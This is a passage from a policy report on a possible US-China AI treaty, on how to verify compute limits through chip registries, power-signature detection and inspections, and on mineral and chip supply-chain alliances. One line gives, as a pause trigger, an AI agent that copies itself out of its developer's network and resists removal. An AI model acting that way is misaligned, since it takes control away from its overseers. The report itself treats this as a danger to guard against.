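Salib concludes that Washington must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. Chips are an obvious means of pressure, but a threat gives China a reason to sign only if the United States would ease its controls in return. The most plausible bargain seems to be a common ceiling, with China getting some access to chips for as long as inspections succeed. The United States would have to give up part of its lead, and China would have to accept less secrecy.

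### An order for the negotiations

Neither country is ready to slow down yet, but both have plenty to discuss, according to Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*. MIRI's drafters also expect to build up to their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building, as in earlier arms control. The American-Soviet START treaty on nuclear weapons took nine years of intermittent talks. With AI changing every few months, officials cannot afford to settle each stage completely before they prepare the next. A workable order would be:

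1. **Make the incident channel usable.** The two governments list the incidents that require a message and, to avoid the delays of the Medicare breach, agree on a contact office and a deadline. They can test the channel with an exercise before they need it.
2. **Exchange notice of the largest training runs.** Each government first requires its own developers to report them. Notice of the planned compute and date reveals little about how a model works, and each side can compare it with what its satellites and intelligence services see.
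3. **Agree on what would justify a pause.** This means specific test results or incidents, such as an agent that copies itself out of a developer's network and resists removal. Governments can reach this agreement while they still disagree about how likely such an event is.
4. **Set a ceiling that both can check.** It should start with a fixed term and a date for review, since a government will accept an uncertain bargain more easily if it can see when it may renegotiate.
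5. **Bring in the other states that matter.** These are mainly the suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines, and countries with enough data centres to host a forbidden training run.

Taiwan needs a separate arrangement, because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China would not accept it as a treaty party. Scher and colleagues point to a nuclear precedent. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement that also involves the United States. A similar agreement could cover its chip factories.

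## Checking that a limit on AI development is kept

A limit on AI development is worth signing only if each side has a good chance of catching the other cheating. In the payoff example, the required chance ranged from one in three to about nine in ten, depending on what a government expected to gain from winning. Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it.

Nuclear treaties are the main precedent, but Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, finds that AI researchers often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that a civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, while in arms control, states check one another under an agreed protocol. The United States and China would need the second kind. Its checks can be very intrusive, as under the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, or entirely remote, like the sensor network for the nuclear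 test ban. According to Panda, politics has limited nuclear verification more than technology has, and he expects the same for AI.

Checking that a limit on AI development is kept involves four steps. The table mostly follows Ansari, who rated the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms, and Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024).

| Step | Question | Usable now | Still in development |
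|---|---|---|---|
| Declare | How many chips exist, and who has them? | Company records, customs data | Global chip registry |
| Confirm | Is the declaration true and complete? | Inspections, satellite images | Location checks by the chips themselves |
| Monitor | What are the chips doing? | Cloud billing records, coarse power readings | Detection of training from power use, re-running of declared work, counters in chips |
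| Investigate | Does a suspicious sign mean a breach? | Inspections, interviews, whistleblowers | Neutral data centre for checking secret work |

Scher and Thiergart find that most verification methods need years of research, but that physical access can often replace the missing technology. Governments could therefore start checking much sooner if they let inspectors in than if they insisted on remote checks.

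### How many chips a training run needs

Inspectors first have to know how large a violation would be. The calculation is simple:

training compute = number of chips × speed × utilisation × time

A chip's speed is the number of operations it can perform each second, and its utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at 40% utilisation it performs about 4 × 10¹⁴. A cluster of 100,000 such chips performs about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reaches 10²⁶ operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

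| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |

The last row helps explain why MIRI's draft treaty requires monitoring for anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen of these chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the draft's ban begins. The table also shows that a low ceiling is much harder to police than a high one. Inspectors have months to find a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips before it reaches 10²⁶ FLOP, but only three days before it reaches 10²⁴.

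### Why a fixed threshold loses force

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for controlling AI hardware. Four would ban training runs above a certain size, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers above 10²⁵ FLOP, rather than a ban. Ansari points out that the EU has no independent technical way to check the figures companies report.

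Better algorithms steadily weaken any fixed number. Suppose an ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, or 100,000 chips for 29 days. At the rate MIRI's drafters assume, a fall of two-thirds a year, the same ability in the same time would take:

- about 33,000 chips after one year
- about 11,000 after two years
- about 3,700 after three years
- about 1,200 after four years.

Faster chips would lower these numbers further. A threshold for training compute may also miss the ability that developers add after the initial training.

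Frontier training runs keep growing, so more and more models exceed a fixed compute threshold, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's to 10²⁶. But the ability that first worried regulators takes less and less compute to reach, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Whether it should rise or fall depends on its purpose. A threshold that selects the few most advanced developers for extra scrutiny should rise with the frontier, while the threshold for a ban meant to keep a dangerous ability out of reach has to fall.

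Al Ramiah and colleagues, who proposed the compute pause button, want an expert panel to revise the threshold regularly. The panel could lower it whenever a model matched an earlier level of performance with less compute. The proposal includes a large safety margin because tests of ability are still imprecise. The margin is essential, since the panel would learn of a more efficient method only after somebody had used it.

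### Declaring chips and sites

Each state would begin by listing its AI chips, their owners and their locations. New chips would be easier to track than existing ones because few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that follows every chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data centre. Each chip would have its own identifier, and a registry would record every transfer. Ansari expects such a registry to need engineering work but no fundamental research. Customs data can already reveal unusual trade flows. If tracking failed, the parties could halt production at the few plants involved, though at an enormous cost to the industry.

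Older chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that researchers could trace many of these with more work, but that around a million chips might remain unaccounted for.

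Smuggling makes it harder to get honest declarations of chips. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. If those chips all worked together at the speed assumed above, they could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about six days, but they are probably of various types and spread over many sites. China would be unlikely to declare them if it expected to lose them, so a treaty may have to promise that chips declared at the start can stay where they are.

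### Confirming the declaration

Inspectors can check a declared data centre by visiting it, counting the chips and installing cameras that show whether anyone removes any chips. Ansari rates inspections as ready for use, but they require many staff and cannot monitor a site continuously.

Chips could also help confirm their own location. A server at a known place sends a chip a coded challenge and measures how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is near. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The chip has to protect the secret key it signs its replies with, since anyone who extracted the key could imitate the chip elsewhere. Exporters have their own interest in location checks, as a condition of sale.

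Undeclared sites are the harder problem. Large data centres are easy to see in satellite images because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it has cooling towers, which are rare on buildings of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. The smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building.

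Electricity records can narrow the search for data centres, because data centres draw power steadily day and night. But smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines do too. The world also has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and inspectors would still have to find out which of them train AI.

These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide chips. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think sites at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They think the search for hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as the threshold falls. On the estimate above, a capability that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 10,000 in two years, which is near the smallest number satellites can reliably detect. However, the 10-megawatt detection limit comes from a single analysis of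 public images, and intelligence agencies can probably detect smaller sites.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments should rely mainly on tracking chips and less on searching for secret data centres. Chips at several sites can increasingly train one model together, so a rule applied to each building separately would miss part of the activity. A complete chip registry would also make the search easier over time, because only chips that predate the treaty could be missing from it.

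### Monitoring what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can audit chip use like a company's accounts. The operator records what every chip did, the inspectors check the records, and any unexplained chip time must be too little for a forbidden training run. Cloud providers already collect much of this information for billing.

The lower the limit, the larger the share of a site's chip-hours that inspectors have to verify. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours under the assumptions above. A site with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors have to verify at least 92% of them to rule out such a run. For a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, they have to verify at least 99.92%.

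A site's **power use** can reveal AI training without relying on the operator's records. In large training runs, the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Answering users' questions produces a much less regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. On simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

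That false-alarm rate would still mean about three false alarms a day at an honest site. Kimpson and his co-authors therefore also tested observation over a whole day, which cut false alarms to 0.1% of runs. Even with the most effective disguise they tried, the method detected at least 87% of runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required about two to four times as much compute. These results are encouraging, but nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm can trigger false alarms.

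A second trial, reported in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), used real hardware. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its current for 23.4 hours. He gave a detection program examples of only the declared activity (answering prompts and sitting idle), and it flagged everything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training he had scheduled, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared activity.

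If its reference recording is faulty, the program can miss training without giving any warning. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and test the monitor with work they know to be training. The trial also involved only one chip and a tiny model. If 100,000 chips each produced a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 270,000 a day, so they would need a way to combine the signals before investigating.

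**Re-running declared work** can show whether the operator's description is true. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and gives inspectors a hash of each copy. The hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file but does not reveal its contents. Inspectors later repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training to see whether they get the same result. Ansari thinks such protocols are plausible but still need research. Exact repetition is difficult because the same calculation can produce slightly different results.

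**Network taps** could apply the same idea to all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that hashes this traffic. The operator keeps the original data, and inspectors can later demand any part of it to check. If a share p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding one, however much traffic there is.

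Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, so one interested government could pay for it alone. The taps would make it hard to send the results of secret work out of the building over the network, but they would not directly detect the work.

**Limits on data connections** could prevent forbidden training. Inspectors would allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only slow ones outside it. The group could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart find this especially promising, while Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt its long-term value because developers are learning to train with much less communication between chips. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion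 parameters (adjustable weights) across continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the most advanced training, so the limits may work for some years but should not be the only safeguard.

### Features built into chips

The chip could do some of the monitoring. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and software can interfere with them. A stronger design adds a separate security processor in a sealed case. This processor records how much the main chip computes and destroys its secret keys if someone opens the case. The chip could also require a licence that expires, and slow down or stop unless the responsible authorities renew the licence.

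Ansari says that counters of this quality, and licences enforced by the chip, still need research. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If algorithms keep improving at the rate MIRI's drafters assume, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 400 to 6,500 in that time, so a treaty delayed until then would start with far more developers to watch. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of the security processor in under two years and add it to existing chips, so it is the better investment.

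No chip will resist every attack by a state that owns it. Ansari argues that chips do not have to, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find, and that a state could hardly alter thousands of them one by one. He is more worried about a hidden flaw introduced during design or manufacture, because it would affect every chip in the series. Remote licences, like the pause button, also raise the question of who holds the key. Schemes that require several governments to approve a shutdown have been proposed but not put into practice.

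Few people are working on this. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes a small group of engineers. If the United States and China agreed on a pause today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* by David (in Somerville) (2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort. Inspectors can check that a building has no power much more easily than they can check what its chips are calculating. Better verification technology could let permitted work continue, which would make a pause far less expensive and governments more willing to accept one.

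### Investigating doubts

An alarm, a gap in the chip registry or a tip from an employee does not prove a breach. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) sketches a procedure for an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. A jointly run technical office compares data centre records with chip inventories. If they do not match, the office requests managed access, in which inspectors see only what they need to settle the question. The two governments decide beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences are.

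Whistleblower programmes and interviews can reveal violations that sensors cannot detect, such as breaches of the research ban in MIRI's draft. Scher and Thiergart expect both methods to be effective, and both have strong precedents. But an employee who reports a secret state project takes a great personal risk, so a treaty would have to offer safe ways to report and protection abroad. A tip would justify an investigation but not prove a violation, since the informant could be mistaken or lying.

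Investigations have to be fast. A cluster of 100,000 chips can complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, so the run could finish during a month of argument about access. The treaty should set a deadline of a few days for access and require the operator to switch off the disputed chips until the inspectors have finished. Without the shutdown, a government could gain by delaying.

How many inspections to allow is a political decision. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which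 were the ones that required inspections.

### Protecting secrets during inspections

The Soviet Union also had reason to fear that inspectors would spy, and AI inspections carry the same risk. An inspector who can see what a chip is calculating may also learn how a company trains its models or what the military uses them for. A rival can use even an honest list of chips and their locations to work out how much computing power a country has and where to attack it. Giving inspectors less access protects these secrets but leaves more doubt about whether the limit is being kept, and domestic opponents of the treaty can use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks.

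Several of the methods above reduce the conflict. Power meters and cameras work without access to code. Hashes let a developer commit to a record without showing it. Inspectors can have the sensitive work repeated in a neutral data centre and learn only whether the result matches. Cryptographers are also developing ways to prove that a calculation followed the rules without revealing its contents, but the survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists seven problems that must be solved before such proofs are practical.

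These solutions often move the problem of trust to the equipment. Neither government would accept a monitoring chip that the other had made, and no known test can fully rule out a hidden flaw. Cankaya and colleagues avoid this by splitting the light in the optical cable that carries the hashes. The inspectors receive their copy directly, and the operator can read everything sent to them and confirm that it contains only the hashes, so neither side has to trust the other's processors. A neutral data centre is harder to arrange, because each country would have to believe that the other could not steal its models from it.

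Daley warns that better AI will make the conflict worse in one respect. It will help inspectors detect violations, but it will also help them infer more secrets from the same data, so a measurement that seems harmless when governments sign a treaty may reveal much more a few years later. The parties should therefore limit how long inspectors keep the raw data and review the permitted measurements as often as they review the threshold.

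Governments can test such arrangements before they agree on any limit. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union held two Joint Verification Experiments, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Panda recommends preparing the technical work for AI now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange among verification experts. American and Chinese engineers could begin by testing power meters and network taps on a small cluster that runs only published models, so that neither side risks revealing secrets.

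## Weighing the pressures that push states into AI alliances

Most governments will never take part in talks between the United States and China on limiting AI. But they still have to decide whose chips, models and minerals to rely on, and both countries press them to choose. To judge what an alliance is worth, a government first has to work out what it depends on and what others need from it.

### Taking stock

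A government should list the inputs its economy cannot do without and trace each one to the country where supply could stop. Direct import figures can understate this dependence. Only 18% of American gallium metal imports between 2021 and 2024 came directly from China, according to the US Geological Survey summary *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026). But China makes 99% of the world's primary gallium, so much of what Canada, Japan and Germany sold to the United States was probably first produced there.

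What an economy would lose if supply were cut off is a better measure of its dependence on a material than what it spends on imports. The United States spent only about $15 million on gallium metal in 2025, yet its makers of radar and communications chips need it. *Quantifying Potential Effects of China’s Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024) presents a US Geological Survey model of such losses, which estimates how prices and quantities would settle after a disruption.

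Others might need a country's mines, factories, spare electricity or investment funds. Ore alone is worth less than it seems, because the buyer still needs a refinery, and that is usually in China. Latin America mines around 40% of the world's copper, but apart from lithium it refines only about a fifth of the key energy minerals it mines, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA).

A government should also ask whether it could withhold the asset on its own authority. According to the Elcano Royal Institute, American pressure led ASML to stop selling its advanced machines to China, and led South Korean companies to restrict memory sales and upgrades to their Chinese plants. The Netherlands and South Korea therefore share control of their chokepoints with Washington.

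If a state depends on others and has little they need, it should build up stocks and find more suppliers before it bargains. If it has something scarce, it can ask for chips or guaranteed access to models in return, and it should do so before it joins an alliance.

### Who supplies what in 2026

The available market shares measure different things. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) counts contract chipmakers' revenue, including from older types of chip. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* gives a rounder figure for advanced chips only. For memory, Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) covers the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI compares AI chips by total computing power, which is more useful here than the number sold. Lithography is simpler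 because ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet machines, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. The figures for rare earths come from the IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* (2026).

| Stage | Largest supplier | Others | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), about 90% | Samsung, Intel | Australian Institute of International Affairs |
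| All contract chipmaking | TSMC, 72.5% | Samsung 5.9%, SMIC (China) 5.4% | TrendForce |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML (Netherlands), 100% | None | TechInsights |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea), 50% | Samsung 33%, Micron (US) 18% | Counterpoint Research |
| AI chips | Nvidia (US), over 60% | Mostly Google and Amazon | Epoch AI |
| Refined magnet rare earths | China, over 90% | Malaysia, United States | IEA |
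| Other refined critical minerals | Top country for each mineral, 72% on average | Varies | IEA |

The top country in the last row is usually China. An earlier IEA study found that China was the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals.

A company can quickly lose much of its lead without weakening its country's position. SK Hynix's share of high-bandwidth memory fell from 64% to 50% in a year, but Samsung gained more than SK Hynix lost, so South Korea's combined share rose from 79% to 83%. Competition between the two companies therefore does little for a government worried about depending on one country.

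### When a chokepoint gives real power

A large market share gives a state power only if buyers cannot get round it. That is most likely when there are few suppliers, substitutes take a long time to develop and buyers hold small stocks. A simple calculation combines the last two:

gap = time to replace the supply − time that stocks last

If a state has six months of stock and needs three years to build a replacement plant, a full cut-off leaves a gap of two and a half years. If the cut-off stops only half the supply, the stock lasts a year and the gap shrinks to two years.

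American gallium users are in a weaker position than in this example. At the end of 2025 they held about 3,400 kilograms, which was about two months' supply when they were using 19,000 a year. Three years' supply would cost only about $33 million at the average import price for 2025, though buying that much would push up the price. Most of it would have to come from China, so a government has to buy before a dispute begins. The IEA estimates that stockpiling 11 high-risk materials would cost countries other than the dominant supplier less than $900 million a year in total. AI chips are much harder to stockpile because they soon become outdated.

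Replacing a refinery takes a long time partly because skills and machines are scarce. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that only one or two specialised companies supply the equipment to refine gallium to the highest purity. Only one company outside China supplies equipment for an important step in making rare earth magnets, and its machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones. New refineries outside the leading countries also cost between 20% and over 150% more to build, and about 50% more to run.

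Manufacturers could afford these extra costs. If rare earth prices tripled, a car would cost only 0.1% more. The IEA calls the additional expense a "mineral security premium" and compares it to insurance. But a refinery that charges more than its Chinese competitors will lose customers unless governments or manufacturers commit to paying the premium.

Using a chokepoint tends to weaken it, because buyers begin to pay for alternatives, so control over a supply gives the most power in a short dispute. Refining became more concentrated for most minerals in 2025, but less so for rare earths, because of new American projects and higher output in Malaysia.

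### China's mineral controls and the response

The number of mineral products under Chinese export controls has tripled since 2023. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States. *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) reports that American imports of germanium metal fell by 67% in 2025 and the average European price doubled. American gallium imports more than doubled that year, even though the ban was in force until November, while the average price rose by about 30%.

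Resale through third countries probably explains the gallium figures. A country can get around an export ban aimed at it if its trading partners can still buy the material and resell it. In October 2025 China announced rare earth controls that would have made this much harder, because they also applied to foreign products containing Chinese rare earths. The United States has long applied the same principle to chips.

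China's rare earth controls of April 2025 caused the most immediate damage. They required licences for seven elements, and some carmakers outside China had to cut or temporarily stop production. The IEA estimates that a complete cut-off under the expanded controls could put up to $6.5 trillion of economic activity a year at risk outside China, though supplies recovered after the first disruption.

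After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China paused the October controls for a year. It has since extended the pause by only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes a similar extension for gallium and germanium. China never suspended the licensing requirements from April 2025, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

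| Chinese control | Announced | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military users |
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Wider rare earth controls, including foreign products | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The United States responded with negotiations and subsidies. In 2025 it offered up to $6 million for gallium research, awarded $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana, and announced $1 billion for critical minerals. Advanced economies committed about $65 billion of public money to critical minerals that year, more than four times as much as in 2023, but have not yet paid out much of it.

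Even so, China's power over rare earths will probably last into the 2030s. Existing and planned projects elsewhere would meet only about half of the mining needs outside China in 2035, a quarter of the refining needs and less than a fifth of the demand for magnets. The IEA estimates that closing the gap would take around $60 billion over ten years. Until then, Chinese manufacturers keep an advantage even when exports continue. Gallium, for example, costs about five times as much in Europe as in China.

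Poorer states can use a chokepoint too. The Democratic Republic of the Congo restricted its cobalt exports, and the price rose by around 130%. The higher price brings in revenue, but it does not by itself give Congo refineries or a share in AI.

### Access to models and the dispute over distillation

A country can lose access to a frontier model faster than it can run out of any mineral, because foreign customers usually reach the model over the internet and have no stockpile. Anthropic's suspension of two models in June 2026 took effect immediately. A few American companies also own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

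Users can often switch to another model within weeks if a good one is available. Chinese open-weight models, which a government can download and keep, are the obvious backup. The government would need enough chips to run them and could not be sure future versions would be free.

How good this reserve remains depends partly on distillation. In September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying abilities from American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. It alleges that they extracted billions of tokens of output through millions of requests, sharing premium subscriptions and using a grey market of proxies to hide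 where the requests came from. The agencies also think the Chinese government probably knew. According to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026), the advisory lists the models each company targeted.

Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that China's Ministry of Commerce called the charge groundless and accused Washington of a double standard. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reported that the ministry had already claimed in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models.

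Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation has spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 bilingual training examples for an Alibaba model. They also warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

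Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their output to train competing models. It also cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do. An American official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed. The documents show that distillation is common, but not how much of China's progress it explains.

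A government that plans to rely on Chinese models should prepare for both outcomes. If the American official is right, better blocking by American companies would make Chinese models fall behind. If engineering matters more, they will stay close to the frontier. The dispute could also spread to minerals, since export licences are among China's strongest countermeasures.

### Taiwan, tariffs and the Gulf

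A war or blockade around Taiwan would hit nearly every country that uses advanced chips. TSMC's most important production lines for AI chips were fully booked in the second quarter of 2026, and the whole industry is short of such capacity, so other factories could not take over the work. Intel and Samsung both brought chips of the newest generation to market before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), but they would need years to match TSMC's volumes. An alliance can promise its members priority in a shortage, but it cannot replace the lost production.

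The danger to Taiwan can also draw a state closer to the United States for military reasons. Karl Ragas, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that the Philippines could use a place in the chip supply chain to gain stronger defence commitments, since the United States and its allies would have to keep the surrounding sea routes open. His argument is plausible, but a factory that matters to American supply also gives China more reason to put pressure on the country hosting it.

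**Tariffs** give Washington influence over countries that export to the United States. For example, India's interim trade deal is arguably the strictest of the recent American deals on rules of origin, according to *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari, 2026). These rules determine whether a product counts as Indian for tariff purposes, and they can stop Chinese goods from entering the United States through India at a lower tariff. They therefore give Indian manufacturers a reason to replace Chinese parts, even if their government never promised to leave Chinese supply chains.

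The Gulf states have the capital and cheap energy that AI companies need while American power grids are under strain. The Elcano Royal Institute says the United Arab Emirates has moved away from China and gained a place in the American-led supply chain in return, partly because of its sovereign wealth funds. Bhandari reports American concern that the Emirates still work with China on AI. The main weakness of the Gulf's offer is its location. The Middle East conflict of 2026 closed the Strait of Hormuz and disrupted shipments of helium, which chipmakers use, as well as aluminium and sulphur. Countries that move much of their computing to the Gulf may reduce their exposure to a crisis in Asia, but they take on the risk of conflict in the Middle East.

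### Four ways to respond

One option is to align with Washington, as Japan, Israel and the Philippines have done. The United States and its partners supply the design, lithography, memory and fabrication behind the best AI chips, and China cannot yet replace them. The Elcano Royal Institute supports alignment on economic grounds, arguing that no country can pay for the whole supply chain alone and that states with minerals but little industry need partners with capital. Members of the American-led Pax Silica can also expect priority if supplies are disrupted.

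The case for joining an alliance is weaker for a country that only wants to buy chips. The Elcano Royal Institute itself thinks the risk of new restrictions on outsiders is falling, because American technology companies want to keep their foreign markets. Being an ally also doesn't guarantee access. In June, customers in allied countries lost Anthropic's two models along with everyone else.

**States could work with China**, which offers cheap models that users can run themselves, dominates mineral refining and is catching up in ordinary chips. The Chinese company CXMT raised its share of the standard computer memory market from 4% to 10% in a year. Russia has few alternatives because Western sanctions cut it off from advanced chips. The Elcano Royal Institute does not recommend working with China, but says the case for it would be stronger if progress slows and most users are content with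 a good, cheap model. Making chips quickly and at low cost would then matter more than being at the frontier, which would put China in a strong position.

Progress has not slowed so far, and China is short of computing power itself. Bhandari notes that Chinese companies are giving up promising export markets such as India to meet demand at home. A partner can therefore expect models and minerals from China, but probably not large numbers of advanced chips. China's record with minerals also shows that it is as ready as the United States to use other countries' dependence as leverage.

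**A state can hedge between the United States and China.** If it deals with both, it can get American chips and Chinese components, and neither power can cut it off completely. Kazakhstan has joined organisations led by each. Bhandari expects India to keep guarding against any crippling dependence on the United States, even though it signed Pax Silica in February. If India excludes Chinese companies from its AI supply chain, he thinks the decision will be its own, as it was with Huawei's telecoms equipment.

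Hedging works best for a country that both sides want, and few countries have a market the size of India's. Even India relies on Nvidia and Google for its processing power. The Elcano Royal Institute warns that Washington will tolerate a middle position only as long as Washington itself judges that it does not endanger critical supply chains. Before signing contracts, a hedging state should therefore find out which ones would make it lose access to American chips.

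The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would have more power negotiating together than separately. The best AI chips require Dutch machines and South Korean memory, and two Japanese companies make about half of the silicon wafers for advanced electronics. If these countries agreed on common terms, neither superpower could easily replace all of them. They could ask for guaranteed access to frontier models in return for their supplies.

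The EU, which has less than 5% of the world's frontier AI compute according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), shows how hard it is for states to act together. Its Chips Act of 2023 was meant to double Europe's share of chip production to 20% by 2030, but the Elcano Royal Institute finds that governments mostly pursued separate national projects. Germany alone offered Intel more than €10 billion for a factory that Intel never built. The institute concludes that Europe has less bargaining power with 27 industrial policies than it would have with one. Middle powers that pool their chokepoints would also have to withstand American pressure, since many of their products contain American technology.

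Minerals are a better place to start. The IEA argues that no country can build a complete rare earth supply chain alone and recommends closer cooperation on investment. Middle powers could combine their orders to guarantee a new refinery enough customers, and share a stockpile while it is being built. They can do this without first deciding whether to side with Washington or Beijing. If either threatened to cut off supplies, a few months of extra stock would give each middle power more time to decide.

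## Building a supply-chain alliance: Pax Silica

In 2022 the United States invited Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to talks that became known as Chip 4. The four design and make most of the world's advanced chips, so they were the obvious core of an alliance. But South Korea hesitated, because its memory makers had large factories and many customers in China, and the talks never produced a public agreement.

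The United States has sought a wider range of partners for Pax Silica, including some that make chips and others that offer minerals, capital, ports or a large market. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute in January 2026, Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State who leads the initiative, divided the work into membership, policy and projects. Membership has grown quickly since then, but the policies are still vague and there is little sign that the main projects have begun.

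Governments have signed three separate texts under Pax Silica, and a signature on one does not commit a country to the others.

| Text | Date | Signatories | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 24 countries and the EU | Secure supply chains for AI |
| Statement on AI opportunity | June 2026 | 35 countries | Wider use of AI, growth before strict regulation |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 countries | Protection of sensitive technology and infrastructure |

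### What signatories promise and receive

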